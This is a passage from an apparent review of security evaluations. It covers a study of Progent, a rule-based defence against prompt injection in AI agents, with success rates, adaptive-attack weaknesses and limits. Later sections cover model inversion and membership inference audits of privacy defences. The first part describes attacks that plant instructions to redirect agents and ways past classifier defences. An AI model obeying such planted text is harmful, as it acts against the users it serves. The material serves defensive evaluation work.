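| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
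| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up in this test, but the adaptive attack was weak. It succeeded less often than the standard attack, which an attacker who knows the defence can still use, so the adaptation failed. Taking the more successful attack for each application gives a mean success rate of about 4.8%. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. Excluding these tasks raises the mean from 25.8% to about 39% with no defence, and from 4.2% to about 6% with Progent under the standard attack.

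Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. An agent that completes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer of the attacker's instructions, so part of the apparent protection may come from this loss of ability.

The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same weak attack, so they do not show how the defence would perform against a stronger one. Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence on one small model against one hand-written attack, and did not run an optimised attack that uses the model's gradients. The study is not peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds defences of this type. They call the result consistent with the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to defeat, but do not claim to have established it.

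One reason to expect such rules to do better is that an attacker who fools the model must still reach the goal through actions the policy permits, whereas fooling the classifier is enough to defeat a classifier-based defence. But the rules cover only actions, so they do not stop planted text from making an agent write a misleading summary.

### Privacy defences and fixed attacks

A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct recognisable training data from a trained model, such as the face of a person the model learned to identify. Many defences change the model's gradients, which the attack needs, and designers then test them with attack settings chosen for other models. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed only the attack's loss and step size. This raised measured leakage on FaceScrub, a collection of face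 photographs, by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for twelve of the thirteen training methods in their main experiment.

The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the intended person, for some of those methods.

| Training | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
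| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS seemed to reduce leakage by 72 points, but the reduction was 28 points under the stronger attacks. Much of the apparent protection came from an attack that failed to follow the gradients, as with gradient masking in image classifiers. NegLS still helped, and on a second collection of faces its leakage figure hardly changed, from 34.0% to 35.9%.

The measurements also depended on the classifier that scored the reconstructions. With the usual scorer, the standard attack recovered 82.3% of faces from the undefended network and 43.0% from one with strong adversarial training. When Smith and colleagues gave the same images to an adversarially trained scorer, the figures were 46.3% and 90.1%, which reversed the ranking. They treat neither scorer as correct. Evaluators of language models have the same problem with their judges.

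With stronger attacks and the second scorer, a network's robustness to adversarial examples became a better predictor of how much it leaked. Robust networks tended to leak more, perhaps because they rely on features that people can see, which also make a reconstructed face recognisable. If this holds beyond face classifiers, adversarial training weakens privacy more than the usual tests indicate.

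### When an average hides the people at risk

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. They used CIFAR-10 to re-test five defences that have no formal guarantees, and found that earlier evaluation methods understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

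Some of the attacks were badly matched to the defence. HAMP, for example, randomises a network's confidence scores but keeps its predicted labels. A standard attack that relies on those scores identified only 2.1% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that used only the labels identified almost three times as many.

Averaging over the whole dataset caused a larger error. On an undefended network, the standard attack identified 4% of training images at the same false-alarm rate. When Aerni and colleagues measured each image separately across thousands of trained networks, the attack identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Mislabelled and unusual images were the most vulnerable, because a network can learn them only by memorising them.

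The average detection rate is the wrong measure of privacy, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a "defence" publishes whether one person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, this raises the average detection rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the defence would look even better in a larger dataset. A stronger attack would not raise the average, because that person has already lost all privacy and the defence reveals nothing about the others.

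Measuring every image separately took about 20,000 trained networks. Aerni and colleagues reduced this to 64 by choosing 500 images to resemble the most vulnerable ones and planting each in the training data of half the networks. The images have to suit the defence. Mislabelled images work for ordinary training, but a method that learns mainly from unlabelled images needs unusual pictures. One defence, which trains its final network on synthetic images, had looked the most private of the five on average, but the attack's detection rate on its planted images was 72.2%, the second highest of the five.

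They also found that designers had compared their defences with weak versions of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise. DP-SGD can guarantee privacy, but the noise needed for a strong guarantee makes the network much less accurate. DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy with so little noise that the guarantee became meaningless. Other defences of similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this version did on the most vulnerable images.

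This audit would be very difficult to repeat on a large language model. It requires training dozens of networks with and without chosen examples, and a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Rando and colleagues add that language models' training data contains many copies and near-copies of the same text, so it may be unclear whether a given passage was in it.
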